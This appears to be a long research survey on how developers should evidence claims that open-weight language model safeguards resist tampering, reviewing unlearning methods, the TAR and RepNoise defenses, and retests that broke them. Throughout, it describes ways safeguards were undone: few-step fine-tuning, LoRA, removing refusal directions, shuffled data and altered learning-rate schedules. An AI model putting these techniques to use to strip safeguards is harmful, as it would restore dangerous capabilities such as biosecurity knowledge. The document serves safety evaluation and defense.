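# What evidence should back a developer's claim that safeguards resist tampering?

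## What a claim of tamper resistance says

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Its developer will usually have trained it to withhold certain kinds of help, such as help with biological weapons, much as companies do with the models they keep on their own servers. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to defeat such a safeguard by altering the model itself. A developer may cite it as a reason why publishing the weights is safe, and this argument matters more as the models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. The evidence for tamper resistance ranges from test scores to mathematical proofs. How much any of it proves depends on exactly what the developer has claimed, and the phrase "resists tampering"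 doesn't specify most of that.

### What changes when the weights become public

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers that define this function, and even a small model has several billion of them. Developers set the weights by training. In each training step, they feed the model a batch of text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, which repeats this step over trillions of tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a much smaller dataset. That dataset may contain legal contracts, medical notes or answers to harmful questions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant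 that takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers.

Most users of the leading models send requests to a company's servers, so the company can put filters around the model, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but that the user can trivially disable them and nobody can monitor the use centrally.

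Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a significant barrier for many casual users, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere. Any evidence that the safeguards hold therefore has to exist before release, because a later discovery can warn people but cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

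The line between open and closed models is not sharp, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights does not stop customers from removing safeguards this way. The objection is fair, but a host can at least try to inspect the training data, and can withdraw the service when it finds abuse.

Publication also changes whose skill matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. If one professional team removes a safeguard and uploads the modified model, ordinary users who may be unable to remove the safeguard themselves can download that model like any other. A safeguard that defeats most attackers may therefore protect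 very little if one capable attacker shares the modified model.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

Since external controls no longer apply, the developer has to rely on safeguards inside the weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. This leaves the knowledge behind the refused answers in the model. Unlearning targets that knowledge. One family of methods trains the model so that its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) resemble random noise when the text concerns a forbidden subject, while its handling of other text changes little.

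Other methods train the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with an ordinary safeguard and repeatedly simulate fine-tuning attacks on it. After each attack, they adjust the starting weights so that the next one achieves less. Data filtering happens earliest. The developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining text, so the model never learns it and there is nothing to suppress later.

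*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" to mean a change to a model's weights or internal activations. (Bengio and colleagues use the word for secret interference while a system is under development.) The most studied form is fine-tuning on harmful examples. An attacker can also delete some of the weights, merge the model with another, store its weights at lower numerical precision, or suppress the activation pattern that accompanies refusals. Tampering can also be accidental. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which a business fine-tunes a model on harmless data for its own purposes and unintentionally weakens the refusals.

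### Five things a claim has to state

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare model safeguards with household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This narrow rating is useful because the buyer knows what tools, skill and time it covers. They argue that a developer who claims that safeguards are durable in general must test them against all the changes attackers might make to the weights. A developer who cannot do that must describe the limited threat and test thoroughly within it.

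For a model, the description needs five parts: the ability or behavior that the safeguard protects, the attacks covered, the attack budget, the level at which the safeguard counts as broken, and how capable the model must remain after the attack. One can write them compactly. Let *h(t)* be the model's score on the protected ability after *t* steps of an attack *A*, and *u(t)* its score on a test of general ability. The attack succeeds at the first step where

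*h(t)* ≥ *φ* and *u(t)* ≥ (1 − *δ*) · *u(0)*,

i.e. where the dangerous score has reached the threshold *φ* and the model has lost no more than a fraction *δ* of its general ability. Call that step *T(A)*. The claim is then that *T(A)* exceeds the budget *B* for every attack *A* on the stated list. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time in much the same way, using the model's error on the attacker's data in place of a test score. For a list of several attacks they take the fastest, since an attacker is free to choose it.

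A change in any of the five can reverse the conclusion. Tamirisa and colleagues built one version of their safeguard to restrict knowledge about weapons and another to preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues describe the reported benefit for refusals as only marginal. A reader told only that the method "resists fine-tuning" cannot tell which of these results the claim is based on.

The list of attacks matters because safeguards tend to work best against the attacks their designers had in mind. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for making image models resist retraining, changing one element of the attack at a time, such as the attacker's dataset or the training step size. In many cases the protected model relearned the forbidden skill nearly as well as an unprotected one. Safeguards can also fail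 against attacks that involve no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two safeguards designed against fine-tuning, one of them the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, failed when attackers suppressed the refusal pattern or wrote the opening of the model's answer for it.

Budgets are usually stated in training steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 as an example of a reasonable limit. A step count alone is a loose measure because a step may process a few examples or many, and attackers can try again. Qi and colleagues reran published attacks with the training data in a different random order and found that some runs broke safeguards that had survived the original test. The budget should therefore also include the number of attempts.

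The defender chooses the breaking point and can choose a lenient one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) considers two options. The stricter one requires the attacked model to be no more harmful than the original safety-trained model was before any attack. The looser one requires only that it be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, and the paper does not count that as an actual defense.

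The rule about remaining capability excludes attacks that make a model agree to everything but leave it too damaged to help with anything. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The rule also makes the safeguard look somewhat stronger than it is, because an attacker who wants help with one subject may not mind a model that has become worse at the others. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, attacks could reach higher harmfulness scores.

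### A worked example

Suppose a model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model, contains the sentence "Our biosecurity safeguards are robust to tampering." No experiment could contradict this claim, because it doesn't specify how much tampering the safeguards withstand or what they protect. If an outsider restores the model's knowledge in 5,000 training steps, the developer can reply that 5,000 is a lot. If it takes the outsider only 50, the developer can reply that the claim was about the model's refusals, not its knowledge.

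To repair the sentence one needs a measure and some reference points. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of bioweapons. Guessing yields 25%. Let the imagined model score 28% as released and 70% without its safeguard, which is close to what Che and colleagues measured for several unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and for the original. Half of the gap between 28 and 70 is 21 points, so a score of 49% would mean that half of the lost ability had returned. The developer could then write:

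> The model scores below 49% on WMDP-Bio after full or LoRA fine-tuning on any publicly available text, at any learning rate, for up to 2,000 steps of 64 examples each. This holds for the best of 50 attempts, counting only attempts that leave its general-knowledge score within 10% of the released model's.

An outsider can refute this claim with a single run, such as one that scores 52% after 1,500 steps and lowers general knowledge by 6%. A run that needs 3,000 steps to reach that score does not refute the claim, but it shows roughly where the resistance ends. A run that reaches 60% but lowers the model's general knowledge by a quarter does not refute the claim either.

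However, one successful attempt disproves the claim, while 50 failed attempts support it only as far as they resemble the best ones available. Even a true claim may be a poor reason to publish. The example leaves out pruning, merging and every change to activations, and it concerns a multiple-choice test, not practical help in a laboratory. Its precise wording lets the reader see these omissions. At present, outsiders often have no claim of this kind to examine. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports of most frontier open-weight models.

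### Refusing, not knowing, and being hard to teach

Model cards and news reports tend to conflate three claims about a safeguarded model: that it refuses harmful requests, that it lacks dangerous knowledge, and that nobody can cheaply teach it that knowledge. Each claim needs a different test. Evaluators can test refusal by sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. They can test knowledge by asking questions about the subject that are worded to avoid triggering a refusal. They can only find out how hard the model is to teach by trying to train it.

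A model's refusal to answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, since refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and a handful of fine-tuning steps can bring the answers back. Low scores on a knowledge test are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Che and colleagues undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if the unlearning had removed the knowledge.

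Even a model that truly lacks some knowledge may not resist tampering. A trained chemist who has never read about a certain compound may know as little about it as someone who has never studied chemistry, but the chemist will learn about it much faster. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this mathematically with a model whose last layer returns the same value for every input, so its output contains no information about the right answers. The layers below still contain the useful features, and in one case a single training step restores the ability. The construction is artificial and does not establish that filtered models behave this way, but it shows that missing information alone does not guarantee slow recovery.

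A decision to publish weights depends on the claim that the model cannot easily be taught harmful capabilities. The attackers who worry the developer will have full access to the weights after release, and the model's behaviour on the day of publication does not limit what they can turn it into. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Refusals still matter for ordinary users, who do not modify the model, and for hosted models, whose weights the company keeps. A model's ignorance of harmful material matters indirectly, because it may make the model more resistant to tampering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing harmful text from the training data as ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training, but a figure like that has to be established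 by testing attacks on the model, not by showing that the text was removed.

Even a tamper-resistant model that lacks knowledge of a subject can answer questions about it when the user supplies a textbook or paper containing the answer, because this requires no change to the weights. Casper and colleagues note this, drawing on experiments with a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. A developer who relies on missing knowledge as a safeguard needs to report separately what the model can do when given such documents.

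### Why the question is always how much effort

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls a model's resistance strong if no amount of training can push the model past the harm threshold, and weak if doing so takes at least a stated number of training steps. Only weak resistance seems attainable for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this sufficiently difficult.

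An attacker who fine-tunes a model uses the same procedure that gave it its abilities, and nothing in a published file can prevent further updates. A safeguard can make the early updates unproductive or remove useful starting knowledge from the model. But the attacker may keep training, add data, or alter the weights before training begins. In the extreme case, they can overwrite every weight and train a new model, which makes both the safeguard and the downloaded weights irrelevant.

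This extreme case sets a ceiling on how much a safeguard can cost an attacker to remove. If removal cost more than training a comparable model from scratch, a rational attacker would train the model instead. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the pretraining cost for this reason. The ceiling may be much lower than the full cost of pretraining. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that pretraining covers much material irrelevant to any given misuse, while an attacker may need only the relevant part. The essay adds that the ceiling is falling, because better chips and training methods make it cheaper every year to reach a given level of ability. The published weights stay the same, so a budget that seemed out of reach for most attackers at release may be ordinary a few years later.

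## Scores on the released model and what relearning reveals

The easiest evidence to collect for a safeguard involves no tampering. The developer sends the finished model a set of harmful requests and reports how many it refuses, or gives it a test of dangerous knowledge and reports a low score. Neither result establishes what knowledge the weights contain. Experiments, mostly from 2024, showed that a model can easily score near chance on questions about knowledge it still has.

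### The WMDP questions and RMU

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed the public questions to test for dangerous knowledge without revealing it. Academics and technical consultants sketched how an attacker would proceed, then wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The biology questions cover subjects such as historical bioweapons and the reconstruction of viruses. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores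 on the public questions track hazardous knowledge.

The same paper introduced an early form of the unlearning method now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU uses a forget set, here biology papers related to the questions, and a retain set of ordinary text. Let *M(x)* be the activations of the model under training at one chosen layer, and *M₀(x)* those of the original model. RMU adjusts the weights to minimize

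‖*M(x_forget)* − *c*·*u*‖² + *α*·‖*M(x_retain)* − *M₀(x_retain)*‖²,

where *u* is a random direction and *c* and *α* are constants. The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text toward noise, so the later layers have little to work with. The second keeps the activations on other text where they were.

Guessing gives 25% on WMDP-Bio. The early version lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and that of the larger Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points. Based on two tests, Li and colleagues argued that the method did more than mask the knowledge. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict answers from a model's activations, did barely better than chance. On two sample questions, an automated search for a jailbreak prompt succeeded against the original Yi-34B in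 under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, neither test changes the weights, and Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that stay on a company's servers.

### Undoing it with ten samples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 29.9% on the 1,273 biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original. For comparison, they trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same subjects, and it scored 27.9%. Refusal training leaves knowledge in place, so a model can score near chance and still have the knowledge.

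They then fine-tuned each model on a handful of texts. Ten samples from the retain set, which by design doesn't overlap with the tested knowledge, raised the RMU model's accuracy to 61.6%, recovering 92% of what it had lost ((61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9)). Five samples from the forget set recovered 94%. The refusal-trained copy recovered 80% with ten retain-set samples, so on this measure RMU was easier to undo than ordinary safety training. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to 64.7% without retraining, by removing one direction from its activations at each layer.

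Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, resisted relearning better. Ten samples restored about two thirds of the lost accuracy. But 1,000 retain-set samples restored all of it under every method, and NPO had also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points.

An attacker may not have the developer's datasets, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained models on harmless public information. They picked 15 WMDP questions, gathered online articles on the same subjects, had a language model write general background paragraphs, and filtered out anything that contained an answer. They then retrained the models for one or two passes over this text. To test them, they asked 70 questions without the answer options and had a language model grade the free-text replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B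 originally averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods, applied through LoRA, cut this to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2, recovering 83 to 85% of the loss.

The content of the retraining text mattered. In a multiple-choice version, a model unlearned by gradient ascent (ordinary training run in reverse on the forget set) went from 24.7% to 47.8% after retraining on background paragraphs, and to 43.8% when these were in German. After retraining on gibberish, it scored 25.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes the model less likely to produce each piece of a text but leaves the associations between the pieces. They illustrated this with a model that had memorized lists of names containing a particular pair. After unlearning, they retrained it only on text that broke off at the first name of the pair. The model supplied the missing second name in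 every trial after 17 steps if the pair had appeared seven times in the lists, but never did so if the pair had appeared once.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

One objection to relearning experiments is that the retraining may have taught the model the answers. Hu and colleagues checked this on their other datasets, including one about invented authors, by giving the retraining text to models that had never learned the target facts, and saw no improvement. For WMDP, they relied on the filter instead.

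Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their experiment around the objection. They start from a definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, e.g. whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine that the other answer had been the true one. If the weights after unlearning would then be predictably different, they still carry the answer. In symbols, the knowledge is absent if

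*I(U(θ); Y)* = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights, *U* the unlearning procedure and *I* the mutual information, i.e. how much one quantity reveals about another. Knowledge is hidden if the weights carry the answer but the model doesn't give it. No one can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by splitting the removed facts in two.

Suppose a model has learned 100 unrelated facts, and the developer unlearns all of them. A tester randomly sets aside 20 as the exam.

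1. Before unlearning, the model answers 16 of the 20 exam questions correctly. Afterwards it answers 5, as guessing would on four-option questions.
2. The tester trains the model on the other 80 facts, answers included. Because the facts are unrelated, these 80 contain no clue to the 20.
3. If the unlearning erased the facts, the model learns the 80 and still guesses on the exam, so it stays at about 5.
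4. If the unlearning suppressed the facts, it probably suppressed all 100 in much the same way. Training that lifts the suppression from the 80 will tend to lift it from the 20 as well. Say the model now gets 14.

The nine extra correct answers were not in the training data, so they must have been in the weights. If the tester had used the same 100 facts for training and testing, the model could have scored well in both cases.

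Deeb and Roger trained Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They made up to six passes over the training facts and searched for the best learning rate. The datasets included the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. For RMU and two other unlearning methods, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining.

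Deeb and Roger calculate the 88% by dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original model stays at 16 in the example, the result is 14/16, or about 88%, whereas the share of lost accuracy that returned is 9/11, or 82%. Complete erasure would still give 5/16, or 31%, because a model can guess some answers correctly. The finding clearly holds after this correction, but the 88% doesn't measure the same thing as the 92% from Łucki and colleagues.

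Deeb and Roger also used invented birthdays to test the assumption that the facts are unrelated. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the exam part after training on the rest, a little above chance. This test covers only the birthdays, and it is harder to be sure that learning the answers to some real biology questions doesn't help with others.

High recovery in such a test shows that knowledge was hidden, but low recovery doesn't show that it was absent, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills, because learning one part of a skill helps with the rest, and the original WMDP contains skill-based questions. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the invented birthdays and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods resisted recovery. They warn that tests on facts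 planted this way can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

### Why tampering finds more than prompting

Che and colleagues, who reversed unlearning within 16 training steps, compared eight unlearning methods on one base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested 65 unlearned versions against five prompt-based attacks and six that changed weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from each of four methods. The original model scored 70%.

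| Unlearning method | As released | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Lost accuracy returned by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | all |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

TAR, the simulated-attack method of Tamirisa and colleagues, seems to be the exception, but the model trained with it often produced text that wasn't fluent. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

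An evaluator who tested only with prompts would have judged representation rerouting nearly perfect. Che and colleagues explain that this judgment is unsafe because evaluators can try only a minute fraction of possible prompts (there are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe). The worst behavior an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst that exists. Fine-tuning changes the model directly, so it can expose abilities that an untried prompt might also reach. Che and colleagues compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building for several times its intended load.

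Their data mostly support this. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60. This pattern was found among descendants of one Llama model and isn't guaranteed to hold, but it makes a tampering result a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The case for tampering tests is simpler for open-weight models, because attackers can tamper with them directly. But these tests also give only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, since a longer or better-tuned run may succeed where 16 steps of fine-tuning fail.

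### What a multiple-choice score misses

Many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered from clues in the answer options. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found 405 questions, almost a third of the test, that three models answered correctly without seeing the question.

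This changes the meaning of a score near 25%. A person who knew no biology but always chose the longest answer would get 42%. A model at 29% does worse, which suggests that unlearning disrupted its ability to take the test as well as removing knowledge. Some of the later "recovery" may then be the return of test-taking skill. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found signs of this in cybersecurity questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining helped, and in one of the seven on which it didn't. The sample is small, and the longest-answer trick alone cannot explain a return to 62%. Still, developers could remove much of the doubt by dropping questions that models can answer from the options alone. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) also discusses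 scoring rules that subtract points for wrong guesses.

Picking a letter is also much easier than explaining something. When Hu and colleagues retrained an RMU model on their harmless text, its multiple-choice score rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%. Its free-text grade rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of its replies were one repeated token. An attacker would have gained very little from that model. But when Hu and colleagues reset the layer that RMU had corrupted before retraining, the grade rose to 4.84, although the multiple-choice score reached only 40.3%. The two measures rank the two attacks in opposite order. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) examined twelve methods and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning and doesn't measure what the model writes.

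Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticized the attacks themselves in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. When they trained a small model on questions about some invented authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about others it could not have known. The questions evidently shared patterns unrelated to the facts. Feng and colleagues also examined an attack in which Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% by placing an optimized 100-token string before each question. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and encoding the answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,430. The string itself could therefore have contained the answers, though the calculation only shows that they would fit.

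### Unlearning since 2025

The 2024 experiments are now out of date as assessments of particular methods, but their result for RMU still stands. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an RMU version of Zephyr scored near chance, then regained 27.8 points when retrained. A version unlearned by gradient ascent regained 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, because the unlearning had badly damaged the whole model and the retraining partly repaired it. A recovery figure should therefore be reported with the general score.

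Some newer methods do resist small attacks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retrained two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on 60 samples from the forget set. The version unlearned with NPO alone rose to 63% on WMDP-Bio, while the one with an added defense reached only 36%. But 60 samples is a small attack. O'Brien and colleagues, who turned to data filtering instead, wrote in 2025 that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing techniques. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reduced recovery on several benchmarks, but recovery still grew as the retraining data contained more of the target material. *BLADE* (2026) looked strong before any attack, but one pass over the forget set was enough to damage it. That test used the invented authors, whom models must first learn through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning about planted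 facts applies to it.

In explaining relearning, Hu and colleagues stressed how closely the harmless text relates to the removed subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that the topic plays a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. Its proposed remedy, varying the structure of the text used for unlearning, made this kind of relearning less effective.

Perhaps the most useful change is to compare the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the forget set. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrains both and tests whether they relearn at the same pace. An RMU model rebounded sharply under ordinary weight updates, while NPO with the paper's new update rule stayed close to the reference. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why the attack needs checking too. With one common training algorithm, no model recovered anything, but this isn't evidence of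 robustness, because the attack failed on all of them. Another algorithm ruined every model. Some models that resisted retraining on retained data alone recovered most of the forgotten content once the attacker added some of the forget set.

Matching the reference would be good evidence that knowledge is absent, but the construction by Rosati and colleagues shows that absent knowledge can still be quick to teach. The reference is also hard to produce for large models. Deeb and Roger call it impractical to filter a large model's training data and repeat the pretraining, given the size of the datasets. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) could use such references because its models were small. Its own method, which trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one, takes as many update steps as the original pretraining did.

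## Developers' own attack tests and the retests that followed

A few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary unlearning, so in 2024 several groups built defenses meant to withstand fine-tuning. Two of these defenses are unusually well documented: TAR (tampering attack resistance), the simulated-attack method of Tamirisa and colleagues, and RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024). Both teams attacked their own models before publishing and reported that the safeguards largely held. Qi and colleagues then reran some of those attacks with small changes and broke both defenses. They could also reproduce the original figures, so the developers hadn't misreported anything, but the developers' tests had been too weak to support their claims.

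### How the defenses train the model

RepNoise protects refusals. It starts from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta that already declines most harmful questions, and tries to remove the information an attacker would build on. As Qi and colleagues write it out, the training minimizes

*L(ordinary)* − *α* · *L(harmful)* + *β* · *N(harmful)*,

where *L* is the model's prediction error on a kind of text and *N* measures how far its activations on that text are from random noise. Lowering *L(ordinary)* keeps the model useful. Raising *L(harmful)* makes it worse at predicting harmful answers, and lowering *N(harmful)* scrambles its activations on them at every layer, whereas RMU does this at only one. The recipe is delicate. In the tests that *Representation Noising* reports, more passes over the defense's training data produced a model that was easy to attack, and the number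 of training samples made a large difference.

Most of the later dispute over TAR concerns the version that restricts biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tamirisa and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method similar to RMU. On its own this lowers the WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again to 61.6% on average. They then harden the model in 750 rounds, each of which works roughly as follows:

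1. They take a copy of the current model and fine-tune it for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, they measure how confidently the copy predicts biology text that the simulated attacker hasn't used.
3. They calculate which change to the copy's weights would reduce that confidence, and apply the same change to the original model.
4. They add an adjustment that keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text where it was.

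In symbols, they look for weights *θ* that minimize

*λ* · average over attacks *A* of *R(A(θ))* + *K(θ)*,

where *A(θ)* is the model after a simulated attack, *R* its confidence on biology text and *K* the damage to ordinary abilities. The constant *λ* sets the price of resistance. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the average WMDP-Bio score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%. The undefended model scores 67.3% on the same general questions.

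Step 3 is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects every step of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. Earlier work had trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this makes the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack but stay low at later steps. They therefore maximized entropy instead, which measures how evenly the attacked model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. In the simulated attacks, this effect lasted through all 64 steps.

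### What the authors tested and claimed

The RepNoise team assumed an attacker who has the weights but changes them only by fine-tuning. According to Qi and colleagues, the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The main tests covered three learning rates (the size of each weight update), and the team acknowledged that higher ones could break the defense. An early warning came from the preprint for TAR, a competing defense. After Tamirisa and colleagues ran five of their own fine-tuning attacks on RepNoise, jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time. The rate was 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training, but that was a newer Llama model, so the two rates aren't fully comparable.

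The abstract of the August 2024 preprint on TAR claimed that the safeguards survived "thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changed this to "hundreds" in its abstract.

| TAR, biology version | Preprint, 2024 | ICLR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 28 | 26 |
| Length of attacks | mostly 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
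| WMDP-Bio before attacks | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average WMDP-Bio after attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |

Both averages compare well with the undefended model's 70.5%, but they are a poor guide to the most effective attack, which is the one an attacker would pick. In the published results, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or lower, while four raised it to between 60% and 68%. Two of those four used LoRA, and the other two used a smaller learning rate. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed these weaknesses, at least the one to LoRA, in both versions of the paper, but neither abstract mentions them. If a score halfway between the defended and the undefended model counts as a break, six of the 26 attacks broke the safeguard within the paper's stated limit of 500 steps.

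An average also depends on how many near-copies of an attack the developer includes. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the preprint's 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. In the published version, the two LoRA attacks average 65% and the other 24 average 32%. If LoRA attacks had made up half of the list, with the same average for each group, the overall average would have been about 49% instead of 35%.

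Some attacks on the list had also shaped the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a mix of harmless and biology text broke an early version, so they added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulated ones. The score after the corresponding 500-step attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The developers suggest that the remaining weaknesses would be easy to patch too. This result shows that TAR can learn to resist an attack its developers know about, but it is poor evidence about attacks they haven't thought of.

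### The retest

Qi and colleagues used the official models and, at first, the official code. Both original tests had fed the attack data to the model in a fixed order, so a given attack always produced the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. For RepNoise, at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five attacked models was about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. For TAR, they reran three 1,000-step attacks, after which the model had originally scored about 25%, 45% and 25% on WMDP-Bio. With shuffling, the highest score from five runs exceeded 60% for each attack. The original scores lay within the range of the new runs, but the developers had treated each single draw from a wide distribution as the typical result.

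Qi and colleagues next replaced both teams' training code with a widely used library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. The attacks became stronger and more consistent, and RepNoise offered no more protection than no defense. They also found that the original RepNoise attack code mistakenly trained the model on the filler that pads short texts to equal length, along with the harmful answers. Another problem was that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. When they removed this overlap, the defended and undefended models still gave similar results.

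TAR's resistance also depended on how the size of the attack's weight updates changed during training. When the updates started small, grew gradually and later shrank, an attack that had sometimes failed always recovered most of the lost score. This version needed no more computation than the original.

The results with harmless data may be the retest's strongest evidence against any claim that the knowledge was gone. Training on 100 harmless examples restored most of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Training on the retain set alone largely restored the TAR model's biology score. Tamirisa and colleagues had also trained the TAR model on the retain set, for 500 steps without the gentler start, and its score had stayed at 24%. When they fine-tuned it on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its WMDP-Bio score by only two. So not all harmless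 training undoes TAR, but a developer cannot infer from a few runs on harmless data that the rest are safe.

Some of the changes didn't involve training. The first public TAR model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio when Qi and colleagues asked the questions as plain text, but above 45% when they used the chat format the model was built for and had people or another model read the answers. Adding only the start-of-text marker raised its score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

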